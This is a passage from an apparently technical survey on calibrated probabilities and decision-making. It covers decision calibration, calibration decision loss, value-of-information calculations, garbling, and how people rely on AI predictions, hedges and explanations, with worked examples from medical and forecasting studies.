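The mixture also lets an evaluator score beliefs without asking for probabilities, which many people find hard to state. The evaluator draws a threshold at random between 0 and 1, explains the penalty for each of the two mistakes at that threshold, and asks only whether the reader would act. Doubling the resulting loss and averaging over many draws gives an estimate of the Brier loss. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) proves that such an estimate is correct on average for software classifiers whose probabilities are hidden, and derives how much noisier it is than one made from the probabilities themselves. Using the method with people also requires assuming that they choose the action with the lowest expected loss given their beliefs.

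## When can a reader safely take stated confidence at face value?

A reader takes a stated probability at face value by believing it and choosing the best action given that belief. This is safe in any decision task if the stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Of the claims stated at 80%, 80% are then true, so the best action for someone who believes 0.80 is also the best single action for that group of claims. Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that if taking the stated probabilities at face value works at least as well as any other way of acting on them in every decision task, they must be perfectly calibrated.

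In practice no forecast is perfectly calibrated, and when a question has many possible answers, measuring how miscalibrated a forecast is can take an unrealistic amount of data. But a reader who faces only a few kinds of decision doesn't need a forecast that every reader can safely take at face value.

### Simulated and real losses

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to define decision calibration. For example, a doctor might know nothing about each patient except an AI model's stated probability of disease. Leaving the disease untreated has a loss of 0.8 and treating a healthy patient has a loss of 0.2, so the action threshold is 0.20. The model assigns a probability of 0.10 to 60 patients and 0.60 to another 40, so the doctor treats only the 40.

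The doctor can calculate the expected loss before learning any outcomes. If the probabilities are right, 6 of the untreated patients have the disease, for a loss of 4.8, and 16 of the treated patients don't, for a loss of 3.2. The total of 8.0 is the simulated loss, calculated as if the outcomes came from the model's own probabilities. If 15 of the untreated patients and 20 of the treated ones turn out to have the disease, the real loss is 15 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 16.0, twice the simulated loss.

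In general, let *p* be the stated probabilities, δ a decision rule that maps them to an action, and ℓ(*a*, *y*) the loss from action *a* when the outcome is *y*. A forecast is decision calibrated for a family of loss functions if

E[ℓ(δ(*p*), *ŷ*)] = E[ℓ(δ(*p*), *y*)]

Here E is the average over patients, *ŷ* is an outcome drawn at random with the stated probabilities, and *y* is the real outcome. The equation must hold for every pair of a loss function ℓ in the family and a rule δ that is the best response under some loss function in the family, not necessarily ℓ.

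For a doctor whose loss function belongs to the family, the simulated loss of the best response then equals its real loss. This property, called accurate loss estimation, is useful because a hospital may learn its patients' true outcomes late or never, and may have only the simulated loss.

If simulated and real losses agree for every rule in the family, the doctor also has no regret, meaning that no other rule in the family would have had a lower real loss. This is because the doctor's own rule is the best response to the stated probabilities, so it has the lowest simulated loss and therefore the lowest real loss. The doctor in the example does have regret, since treating all 100 patients would have had a loss of only 65 × 0.2 = 13.0. Treating everyone is the best response for doctors whose threshold is below 0.10, so ruling out this regret requires a family that includes such doctors.

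A forecast can mislead a doctor about the loss without causing regret. If 9 of the 60 untreated patients had the disease, their loss would be 7.2 instead of 4.8. Leaving them untreated would still be right, because their real risk of 15% is below the threshold.

Decision calibration also allows individual stated probabilities to be wrong, as long as their average matches the real frequency among the patients who get the same action under a given rule. Suppose the model had stated 0.50 for 20 of the treated patients and 0.70 for the other 20, and 12 in each group had the disease. Both figures are off by 0.10 in opposite directions, so the errors cancel for a doctor who treats all 40. But a doctor with a threshold of 0.65 treats only the second group, and expects 14 of those patients to have the disease when only 12 do.

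### Which decisions each kind of calibration covers

When a question has more than two possible answers, researchers use several kinds of calibration, each of which checks different probabilities. Zhao and colleagues prove that each kind is equivalent to decision calibration for a particular family of loss functions, so it protects the decisions of readers whose losses belong to that family.

Confidence calibration checks only the model's top answer. If the model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, that answer should be right 70% of the time. This protects people who either give an answer or say "I don't know". A right answer has no loss, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and "I don't know" has a fixed loss β between 0 and 1. These people do best to give the top answer if its probability exceeds 1 − β. Simulated and real loss then differ only if the top answers above this cut-off are right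 more or less often than their probabilities imply. The two losses match at every cut-off exactly when the forecast is confidence calibrated.

Even when a model's confidence in its top answer is calibrated, decisions that depend on the probability of another answer can go badly wrong. Suppose a model classifies skin lesions and gives each of 100 patients a 0.60 probability of a harmless mole, 0.10 of melanoma and 0.30 of a third condition. In fact, 60 have a mole, 30 have melanoma and 10 have the third condition. The model is confidence calibrated because its top answer is right 60% of the time. But a doctor who removes a lesion when the probability of melanoma is above 0.20 would remove none of them and miss all 30 melanomas. Much of the work on language models measures only confidence calibration.

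Classwise calibration checks each possible answer separately. Among patients for whom the model gives melanoma 0.10, 10% should have melanoma, and the same should hold for every other condition and probability. This protects people who ask about one condition at a time and answer yes, no or "I don't know", with whatever losses they attach to false alarms and missed cases. The doctor deciding about melanoma would be safe. A doctor with a drug that works against two conditions might not be, as this example with three equally large groups of patients shows:

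| Group | Stated for A, B, C, D | Real frequency of A, B, C, D | A or B, stated | A or B, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The model's probabilities are calibrated for each condition taken alone. For example, it states 0.4 for condition A in groups 1 and 2, and 40% of the patients in those groups have it. But if the drug works against both A and B and is worth giving when the probability that a patient can benefit is above 0.45, the doctor gives it to everyone. Only 40% of the patients in groups 2 and 3 can actually benefit.

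Distribution calibration requires that, among all patients who get the same list of probabilities, the actual frequency of each condition matches its listed probability. This protects every decision-maker, whatever their losses and however many actions they have. But checking it requires enough patients for every list the model might produce. Even with probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 8,008 possible lists for seven conditions and more than 10<sup>23</sup> for a thousand.

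### Limiting the number of actions

Few people choose between thousands of actions, so Zhao and colleagues consider all loss functions with a fixed number of actions, *K*. Suppose a doctor can treat, test or wait. If we replaced all the forecasts that lead the doctor to treat with their average, and did the same for testing and waiting, the doctor would make the same choices. This is because an action that is best under each of several forecasts is also best under their average. If the original forecasts were decision calibrated for three actions, the averaged forecasts contain at most three different lists of probabilities and are distribution calibrated. So for this doctor, decision calibration is as good as distribution calibration.

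Decision calibration also needs far less data, because the number of cases required to check it grows only polynomially with the number of actions *K*, the number of possible outcomes and the precision wanted. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm corrects forecasts that fail the check. It finds the best-response rule that divides the forecasts into *K* regions with the largest average errors, then shifts the forecasts in each region by the average error there. It repeats this until no such division shows an error above a chosen tolerance. The corrections lower the forecasts' squared error, so they do not make the forecasts less accurate, apart from sampling error.

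Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images in seven categories. They trained an image classifier that was right about 90% of the time, recalibrated it on roughly 15% of the images and tested it on another 10%. In one task, a hospital chose whether to treat a lesion, with a high loss for leaving a malignant one untreated and a moderate loss for treating a benign one. Before recalibration, the real loss was generally much greater than the simulated loss. Afterwards, the two almost matched.

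Another test used 500 randomly drawn loss functions, each with three actions. About five rounds of correction brought the simulated losses closer to the real ones, both on average and for the worst of the 500 functions. The correction did this better than Dirichlet calibration, an earlier method. Accuracy rose by 0.40 percentage points and squared error fell by 0.010, but the average loss from the decisions fell only slightly. The main benefit was that decision-makers could better predict their losses.

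The second test used ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, with between 10 and 1,000 categories. Zhao and colleagues took existing classifiers, recalibrated them on 40,000 images and tested them on 10,000. The gap between simulated and real loss shrank even with 1,000 categories. With more categories, however, it shrank less, and the algorithm needed more rounds and was more prone to overfitting. Accuracy rose by 0.30 points on average, and squared error fell by 0.00173. Dirichlet calibration also worked with 10 categories but did much worse with 1,000. Both tests concern image classifiers that output exact probabilities, and most of the loss functions were random numbers rather than real doctors' losses. Band and colleagues later adapted the theory to people who read AI-written text.

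### The most that miscalibration can cost

Someone whose decision lies outside the family has no such guarantee. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) defines the calibration decision loss, or CDL, which measures how much such a reader could lose by trusting forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes anyway. In a given decision task, the loss is the average payoff of a reader who knows the real frequency behind each stated probability, minus the average payoff of a reader who takes the probabilities at face value. CDL is the largest such loss across all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. The limit on payoffs only sets the scale, since doubling every payoff would double the loss.

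ECE can overstate how much a particular reader loses by taking forecasts at face value. In an example from Hu and Wu, a forecaster says 40% on half the days, when it rains 20% of the time, and 60% on the other half, when it rains 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.20. A reader who carries an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of 50% as the real frequency. A reader who carries one when the forecast is above 35% does lose, because they carry it on the 40% days, when it rains only 20% of the time. With the threshold losses used for the Brier score, that reader's average loss is half of 0.35 − 0.20, or 0.075.

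Across all tasks, CDL and ECE constrain each other:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 · ECE

The lower bound follows from the task of naming a probability *a* with the payoff 1 − (*a* − *y*)². In this task, the loss from miscalibration is the average squared calibration error. CDL is at least this large, so it is also at least the square of the average calibration error, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average.

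For the upper bound, suppose the stated probability is *p* and the real frequency is *r*. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, changing the probability from *p* to *r* changes any action's expected payoff by at most |*p* − *r*|. The reader chooses an action that is at least as good as any other at *p*. At *r*, that action's expected payoff can be lower by at most |*p* − *r*| and another's can be higher by at most |*p* − *r*|, so the chosen action is at most 2|*p* − *r*| worse than the best one. Averaged over all forecasts, the reader's loss is therefore at most twice the ECE.

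Gopalan and Hu give two examples showing that neither bound can be improved, apart from small terms. In the example for the upper bound, with the ECE set to 0.05, an AI states 50% for every claim when 55% of them are true. A reader gets 1 for betting correctly on whether a claim is true and 0 otherwise. At 50% both bets look equally good. If the reader always bets on "false", they win 45% of the time instead of 55%, a loss of 0.10, which is twice the ECE. A task where the threshold for betting on "true" is just above 50% gives almost the same loss without a tie.

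In the example for the lower bound, the AI overstates every claim by 0.05, but its stated probabilities are spread evenly from 0.05 to 1. The ECE is again 0.05. A reader with a threshold of 0.50 makes the wrong choice only for claims stated between 0.50 and 0.55, about one claim in 19. The real frequency of those claims is just below the threshold, so the wrong choice loses only 0.05 on average. Over all claims, the loss is 0.05²/0.95 = 0.0026. A task with more actions has more thresholds for claims to fall near, but the limit on payoffs reduces the possible loss at each one, and no task has a larger total loss.

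The same ECE can therefore go with a worst-case loss of 0.10 or 0.0026, depending on whether the errors cluster where they can all affect one decision. A text that asserts everything in the same tone produces clustered errors. In the hundred claims, plain assertion left readers with a confidence of 0.95 when 70% of the claims were true. The worst task for these readers has a threshold just below 0.95, which gives a CDL of 0.25/0.95, or about 0.26, slightly more than the ECE of 0.25.

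A forecaster can also reduce CDL faster than ECE. Hu and Wu consider a forecaster who makes one prediction a day for *T* days, while an adversary who knows the forecaster's method chooses the weather. Their algorithm keeps the expected CDL on the order of log *T*/√*T*. According to results that Gopalan and Hu survey, no algorithm can guarantee an ECE that shrinks faster than about *T*<sup>−0.456</sup>.

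### Small errors near a threshold

A forecaster can be very close to calibrated and still lead people to bad decisions. Hartline and colleagues describe one who says 50.01% on half the days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always rains. Moving each forecast by 0.01 of a percentage point, to 50%, would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. But someone who carries an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% makes the wrong choice every day. The ECE is 0.5001, while two other common measures are only about 0.0001. One is the distance to calibration, which is how far the forecasts would have to move, on average, to become calibrated. The other is the smooth calibration error, which is closely related and also ignores tiny differences between forecasts.

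Hartline and colleagues show that adding random noise to the forecasts limits the damage. Suppose we add a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05 to each forecast. Dry and rainy days then have nearly the same range of forecasts, so it rains on about half the days with any given forecast, and the umbrella carrier is right about half the time. More noise hides the misleading differences better but distorts the forecasts more. If the distance to calibration is ε, the best balance is noise of about √ε, which reduces both ECE and CDL to the order of √ε. No method that adjusts the forecasts without seeing the outcomes can guarantee a better order.

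Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* that such failures are possible however small the smooth calibration error is. In their examples, using the forecasts directly gives an average loss of 1, while relabelling them correctly gives a loss of 0. They also extend the guarantee for noisy forecasts, showing that these do nearly as well as any nearby forecaster's predictions with the same kind of noise, even when those predictions are then optimally relabelled.

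Abrupt switching at a threshold also makes decision calibration harder to check. The results of Zhao and colleagues apply when the expected loss is a weighted sum of the stated probabilities. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) considers outcomes that are quantities, such as investment returns, and people for whom a large loss is more than proportionally worse than a small one. Such an investor needs an accurate forecast of how likely large losses are, not just of the average return. The forecaster can predict further features of the outcome, from which one can calculate the expected loss, but there may be an enormous or even infinite number of them. With *m* features, the number of cases needed to check decision calibration for people who always choose the best action grows at least as fast as √*m*.

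This dependence on *m* disappears if people respond more gradually. In the quantal response model from economics, people choose an action with probability proportional to *e*<sup>−βℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the action's predicted loss and β sets how strongly people favour the better option. If β is 50 and two actions have predicted losses of 0.10 and 0.12, people choose the better one 73% of the time. A tiny change in the forecast changes their choices only slightly. Tang and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed to check and correct a forecast for such people depends on the number of actions and the desired precision, not on *m*.

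Measuring CDL raises a similar problem. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, observe that ECE gives useful guarantees for decisions but in many practical cases can't be estimated from data, while the distance to calibration can be estimated but lacks those guarantees. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, show that CDL has the same weakness as ECE. If perfectly calibrated forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, each number occurs only once in any sample, so the observed frequency of the event for that forecast is either 0% or 100%. The CDL computed from the sample is then at least 1/9, however large the sample, although the true value is zero.

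Rossellini and colleagues respond by measuring errors over intervals of forecasts. This gives a weaker guarantee, which covers only relabellings that keep the forecasts in order. Bairaktari and colleagues ask the reader, roughly speaking, to round each forecast before choosing the best response. Their measure, soft-binned CDL, bounds the loss of a reader who does this in any task with payoffs between 0 and 1. An evaluator can estimate it with nearly the smallest possible error. The problem is less serious for an AI that expresses confidence in a few set phrases or round percentages, because each phrase or percentage recurs often enough to check.

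### Averages, outside knowledge and constant forecasts

All these guarantees are about averages. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% chance of having a disease, and 200 of them have it. The forecast is calibrated, and a doctor with a treatment threshold of 30% is right to treat none of them if the doctor knows only that probability. But 100 of these patients may have a medical history that puts their real risk at 47%, while the other 900 have a risk of 17%. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe decision calibration as a guarantee to the hospital about its patients as a group, which the hospital cannot extend to each patient.

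A doctor who knows the histories could treat those 100 patients and do better. This doesn't contradict the no-regret guarantee, which applies only to rules based solely on the stated probability. Multicalibration, a stronger property, requires calibration within many subgroups as well as overall. Zhao and colleagues warn that it becomes much harder to achieve when the input is as complex as a medical image, and the same is likely true of text.

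A forecast can also meet the guarantees while giving readers little information. In the hundred claims, uniform hedging has a CDL of zero, because no reader could make better use of the same "probably" on every claim. The readers who gave graded hedges too little weight, and so held beliefs of 0.99 and 0.75, have a CDL of at least 0.16, since a reader with a threshold just below 0.75 wrongly acts on all the weak claims. Yet at a threshold of 0.80, these readers lose only 0.09 per claim, compared with 0.14 under uniform hedging. A low CDL means that readers can gain little by reinterpreting the stated confidence, but they may still make poor decisions with it.

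Researchers disagree about how useful calibration is. In 2025 Perdomo and Recht argued that it is useful for communication, because it gives everyone the same interpretation of a probability, but means little beyond that. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) replies that calibrated predictions guarantee better decisions than miscalibrated ones that separate cases equally well. This is right for a reader who takes probabilities at face value, but the improvement can be small, as it was in the skin-lesion experiment. A reader who has seen enough past outcomes to learn what each stated probability means can correct for miscalibration, but someone asking a chatbot a single question cannot.

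## How much is a statement of uncertainty worth to someone who must decide?

Uniform hedging has a calibration decision loss of zero, but it gives readers very little information. The value of information is how much a signal, such as an AI's text, raises the expected payoff of someone making a decision.

To calculate it, the evaluator imagines an ideal agent who knows how often each outcome goes with each possible text. The agent reads the text *v*, updates their belief about the outcome *y* by Bayes' rule, and takes the best response. Their average payoff over all texts is the rational agent benchmark:

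*R*<sub>*V*</sub> = E<sub>*v*</sub>[max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*u*(*a*, *y*) | *v*]]

Without the text, the agent knows only how often each outcome occurs overall, and so takes the same action every time:

*R*<sub>∅</sub> = max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*u*(*a*, *y*)]

The value of information is Δ = *R*<sub>*V*</sub> − *R*<sub>∅</sub>. It is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the text. Nobody who decides from the same text can expect a payoff higher than *R*<sub>*V*</sub>.

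This kind of analysis goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000). They wanted to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable for practical questions about sampling, such as whether another batch of measurements is worth its price. The method was later used in medicine, economics and agriculture, according to *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment*, which applies it to research on protecting the Great Barrier Reef.

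### One hundred claims at three thresholds

Suppose that acting on a true claim pays 1, acting on a false one costs *t*/(1 − *t*), and not acting pays 0. If a claim has probability *p*, the expected payoff of acting on it is

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive when *p* is above *t*, so *t* is the action threshold. Half of the hundred claims have a *p* of 0.90 and half have a *p* of 0.50. The table gives an ideal agent's average payoff per claim:

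| Action threshold | Cost of acting on a false claim | Knowing only that 70% are true | With graded hedges | Value of the hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 4.00 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At 0.4, the agent acts on every claim with or without the hedges, so the hedges are worth nothing. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains that information has value only if it changes the decision. In its example, a health policy is worth adopting if it is expected to prevent more than 500 strokes, so a study that could only lower the estimate from 900 to 700 would have no value for that decision.

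At a threshold of 0.6, the hedges keep the agent from acting on the weak claims, which would lose 0.25 each, so the gain is 0.125 per claim overall. At 0.8, they let the agent act on the strong claims, which gain 0.50 each. The hedges are worth the most, 0.33 per claim overall, at a threshold of 0.7, because an agent who knows only the overall frequency is then indifferent between acting and not acting. They are worth nothing below 0.5 or above 0.9.

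An agent who knew which claims were true would act on only those 70 and get 0.70 per claim at any threshold. The gain from knowing this is called the value of perfect information. At a threshold of 0.8 it is 0.70, of which the hedges provide 0.25. Better wording cannot provide the rest, because the AI lacks the information to identify which of its weak claims are true.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) divides an AI agent's expected shortfall into the part that comes from acting against its own beliefs and the part that comes from not knowing the true state. The second part is what perfect information would be worth to the agent. When the models reasoned before acting, their actions fitted their beliefs better, but their beliefs became less certain, so perfect information would have been worth more.

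### Readers who trust plain assertions

Plain assertion gives an ideal agent no information beyond the overall frequency of true claims, here 70 in 100. If the threshold for acting is 0.8, the agent acts on none of the claims and scores 0. A reader who trusts the text and believes every claim at 0.95 acts on all 100. The 70 true claims add 70 to this reader's score and the 30 false ones subtract 120, for an average loss of 0.50 per claim. This reader would have done better without the text, even though the text's value of information is zero, because that value is calculated for an ideal agent.

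Readers can also waste information in a text. The readers who gave graded hedges too little weight ended up with beliefs of 0.99 for the strong claims and 0.75 for the weaker ones. At a threshold of 0.6, they act on every claim and get 0.25, the same as someone who saw no hedges. At 0.8, they act only on the strong claims and get the full benefit. The value of information doesn't depend on whether readers make this mistake, because it is calculated for an ideal agent who knows how often claims with each wording are true. A reader's actual payoff is the payoff without the text, plus the value of information, minus any loss from misreading the text or choosing badly.

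### What deletion costs

Suppose the AI deletes the 50 weak claims, so readers cannot act on them. At thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8, this works as well as graded hedging, because a well-informed reader would not have acted on those claims anyway. At 0.4, the weak claims were worth acting on, so deleting them leaves the reader with 0.417 per original claim instead of 0.50, a loss of about 0.083. The loss grows as the threshold falls, reaching 0.22 at 0.1.

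The reader at 0.4 would even have been better off with the full list and no hedges. Information can't hurt an ideal agent, but deleting items from the list also removes actions the agent could have taken. An AI that leaves out everything below a certain confidence is in effect choosing an action threshold for all its readers. This would be a poor choice for a pharmacist who wants to hear about every possible drug interaction and can easily check each one.

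Deletion has the advantage that readers don't need to understand hedges. The trusting reader with a threshold of 0.8 goes from losing 0.50 per claim to gaining 0.25. The readers at 0.99 and 0.75, with a threshold of 0.6, go from gaining 0.25 per claim to gaining 0.375. Graded hedging is at least as good as deletion at every threshold, but only for people who interpret it correctly.

None of these payoffs include the time and effort of reading. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent that receives an unclear request weighs the expected gain from asking a clarifying question against the mental effort the question would demand of the user. A writer could weigh hedges the same way and leave out those that would not change what any likely reader does.

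### Garbling

Replacing every graded hedge in a text with "probably" cannot make the text worth more to an ideal agent, whatever the decision. The new text is a garbling of the original, meaning that someone could produce it from the original without knowing which claims are true. An ideal agent with the original could make the same replacement and decide from the result, and so can do at least as well as with the garbled text.

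Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this for statistical experiments, building on work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. The converse also holds for questions with two possible states, such as true and false. If one experiment is at least as useful as another in every decision, then the second can be reproduced by garbling the first. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended the theory to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

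Garbling can remove only part of the information. Suppose the AI attaches the wrong hedge to a random 20% of the strong claims and 20% of the weak ones. Confidently worded claims are now true 82% of the time instead of 90%, and the others 58% instead of 50%. The value of the hedges falls from 0.25 to 0.05 at a threshold of 0.8, and from 0.125 to 0.025 at a threshold of 0.6. In both decisions, the hedges lose 80% of their value when 20% of them are wrong.

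Resolution in the Brier score is the value of information in one particular decision task. The curve *G* gives the best expected payoff at each belief. The value of information is the average height of *G* at the ideal agent's beliefs after reading, minus its height at the belief before reading. Since *G* never bends downwards, spreading the beliefs apart cannot lower the average. For the Brier curve, *p*² − *p*, the value of information is the variance of the beliefs after reading. With graded hedges those beliefs are 0.90 and 0.50, so the variance is 0.04, which equals the resolution. Other decision tasks have their own versions of resolution.

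### Attainable value, unused value and real improvement

The biopsy example comes from *Explanations are a Means to an End*, in which Guo and colleagues use these calculations to evaluate explanations of an AI's predictions, such as a heatmap marking the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the prediction. They define three quantities.

The theoretic value is *R*<sub>*X*</sub> − *R*<sub>∅</sub>, where *X* is everything about the case that the decision-maker can examine, such as the X-ray. This is the most anyone could gain by using *X*. It doesn't depend on the explanation, so a researcher can calculate it before designing one. If it is small, even a perfect explanation of the case could add little to what an ideal agent achieves without looking at the case.

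The human-complementary value is *R*<sub>*X*</sub> − *R*<sub>*A*</sub>, where *A* is the decisions people make without the explanation. To calculate *R*<sub>*A*</sub>, the evaluator gives an ideal agent only these decisions. The agent knows how often each kind of decision is right, so it can even use the decisions of someone who is reliably wrong, by doing the opposite. People's decisions should reflect any useful information they have taken from the case, so the difference is the value of the information they have not used.

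The behavioural value of an explanation is the average payoff of people who get it minus that of people who don't, preferably measured in a randomised experiment. It is negative if the explanation makes decisions worse. It can also be larger than the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than someone who knows only the overall frequencies. Guo and colleagues regard this as a sign of a badly designed task, since telling participants those frequencies could have been enough to improve their decisions.

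They estimated the theoretic and human-complementary values on hospital records that link chest X-rays to blood tests. The task was to predict a heart problem, defined by two blood markers, and the payoffs were those of the biopsy decision with ε = 0.50. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly 25% of the payoff without information about individual patients. An agent who saw only a heatmap, or only a similar past case, gained much less, so most of the value could come only from a better reading of the X-rays themselves.

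The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which suggests that the unaided decisions captured little of what was attainable. But Guo and colleagues generated those decisions by applying a rule-based model to radiologists' reports, and no doctor made them. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well doctors would do, and the case gives no behavioural value.

They calculated behavioural values from two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Highlighting the words behind the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 0.10, showing similar reviews raised it by 0.08, and highlighting random words raised it by 0.07. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is genuine, so much of the improvement from the other two methods may have had another cause. The AI was better at this task than the participants, so anything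 that led them to follow it more often would have raised their accuracy.

In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The explanations changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. Nearly all the explanations added almost no information to what people's unaided decisions already contained. Guo and colleagues argue that doing this calculation beforehand would have predicted the disappointing result.

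Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, but one used two features of the houses that the researchers had disguised, so its predictions contained more information that participants could not work out themselves. That model reduced people's average error by 6.24 percentage points and the other by 5.96, a small difference with overlapping uncertainty intervals.

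The difference was larger when the explanation highlighted where the AI had information that people lacked, with error reductions of 6.94 and 5.31 points. With an ordinary explanation, the better-informed model reduced error by 5.88 points, about the same as with no explanation. The researchers created the gap in people's knowledge by disguising the features, so the experiment can't show how often such gaps occur in practice. It suggests prioritizing hedges on claims whose reliability readers can't judge for themselves.

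Even useful probabilities may have little effect on decisions. The same paper analyses data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the attainable value, while people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their revised judgments contained about 30%, less than half the value of the predictions.

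### When an explanation adds nothing and a hedge does

*Explanations are a Means to an End* includes a proof that sounds paradoxical. If *X* is the case, *Ŷ* the AI's prediction and *Z* an explanation calculated from both, then

*R*<sub>*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*</sub> = *R*<sub>*X*, *Ŷ*</sub>

The explanation *Z* has no value to an ideal agent who already has the case *X* and the prediction *Ŷ*. Since *Z* is a fixed function of *X* and *Ŷ*, the agent can work it out, so seeing it changes neither the probability of any outcome nor the best action. In Blackwell's terms, the signals with *Z* and the signals without it are garblings of each other, because the agent can drop *Z* from the larger set or recalculate it from the smaller one. By the same argument, the prediction has no value to an ideal agent who can see everything the AI used as input.

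Explanations can still help real people, who can't extract everything from an X-ray. A person may perceive the case inaccurately, or may have the right beliefs and still choose badly, and an explanation can help with both problems. But as Guo and colleagues point out, anyone who offers an explanation of this kind is assuming that its recipients aren't ideal agents.

A hedge can be useful even to an ideal reader. Someone who asks a chatbot where a racing-car designer was born can't see the model's confidence in its answer. If that confidence is related to whether the answer is correct, and the hedge reflects it, then the hedge gives the reader information they couldn't have worked out from what was on the screen, so the proof doesn't apply.

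Guo and colleagues similarly argue that people who know nothing about how cases, predictions and outcomes are connected have no basis for judging a prediction or a heatmap. Such people could benefit only from direct information about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

Hedges based only on information the reader already has are as redundant to an ideal reader as explanations are. If a program added "probably" to every sentence containing a date, an ideal reader could apply the same rule without the program. Similarly, if an AI summarised a contract using only its text, its hedges would add nothing for an ideal reader who had the contract, though they might save an ordinary reader some work.

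A hedge's value also depends on what else the reader knows. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, give an example with two coin-flip signals and an outcome that depends on whether they differ. Either signal alone is worthless for predicting the outcome, but together they determine it. Similarly, the importance of a warning that a dose is unsafe for people with kidney disease can depend on whether the reader has the disease. An evaluator who ignores what the reader already knows could greatly undervalue such a warning.

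### Trusting too much and trusting in the wrong places

People who do badly with AI advice are usually said to rely on it too much or too little. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish this problem from failing to tell good advice from bad. They define reliance as how often a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own.

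Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one is right on each. The AI has a 90% chance of being right on 60 of the questions and a 20% chance on the other 40. An ideal agent who can tell the two groups apart follows the AI on the 60 and the person on the 40, and expects 86 right answers. Always following the AI would give an expected 62, and always following the person 38, so the baseline is 62 and the attainable gain is 24 answers.

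Now suppose the person follows the AI 70 times, on 50 of the 60 questions where it is reliable and 20 of the 40 where it isn't. They can expect 66 right answers, 20 fewer than the ideal agent. To divide this loss, the evaluator asks how well an ideal agent would do if they also had to follow the AI 70 times. They would choose the 60 reliable cases and 10 of the others, for 80 right answers. The two losses, as shares of the attainable gain, are

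- reliance loss: (86 − 80)/24 = 25%
- discrimination loss: (80 − 66)/24 = 58%

A general warning that AI makes mistakes could make this person's decisions worse. Suppose it led them to reject, at random, 10 of the 70 recommendations they had followed. They would then follow the AI as often as the ideal agent does, so the reliance loss would be zero. But they would expect only 62 right answers, because those 70 recommendations were right 70% of the time.

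Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and others, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with AI advice. People with this advice did better than people alone or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve the results further, and Bansal's team suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal. But the reliance loss was very small, and most of the shortfall came from people misjudging which questions to follow the AI on. For this kind of problem, a uniform "this may be wrong" is unlikely to help much, but hedges that vary with the AI's reliability could.

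The two losses can also move in opposite directions. In an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, participants who gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's judgment immediately. Participants also did better when stating a probability than when making a yes-or-no prediction, which is another reason to measure beliefs and decisions separately.

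### When every text is different

All these calculations require knowing how often each outcome occurs with each signal. This is easy to estimate if the signal is one of five hedges, but two long answers are almost never identical. If an evaluator treats every text as a separate signal, each one appears only once, with a single outcome. The ideal agent can then match every text to its recorded outcome and get a perfect score. This is overfitting, in which a rule learned from a sample captures chance patterns as well as real ones.

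For example, suppose an evaluator collects many plainly asserted claims, each worded differently, of which 70% are true. At a threshold of 0.8, the wording is worth nothing. But an agent who has memorised which text goes with which outcome gets 0.70 per claim, the full value of perfect information. If the evaluator instead groups the claims into random pairs and uses the share of true claims in each pair, the estimated value is still about 0.49. With random groups of ten, it falls to 0.09.

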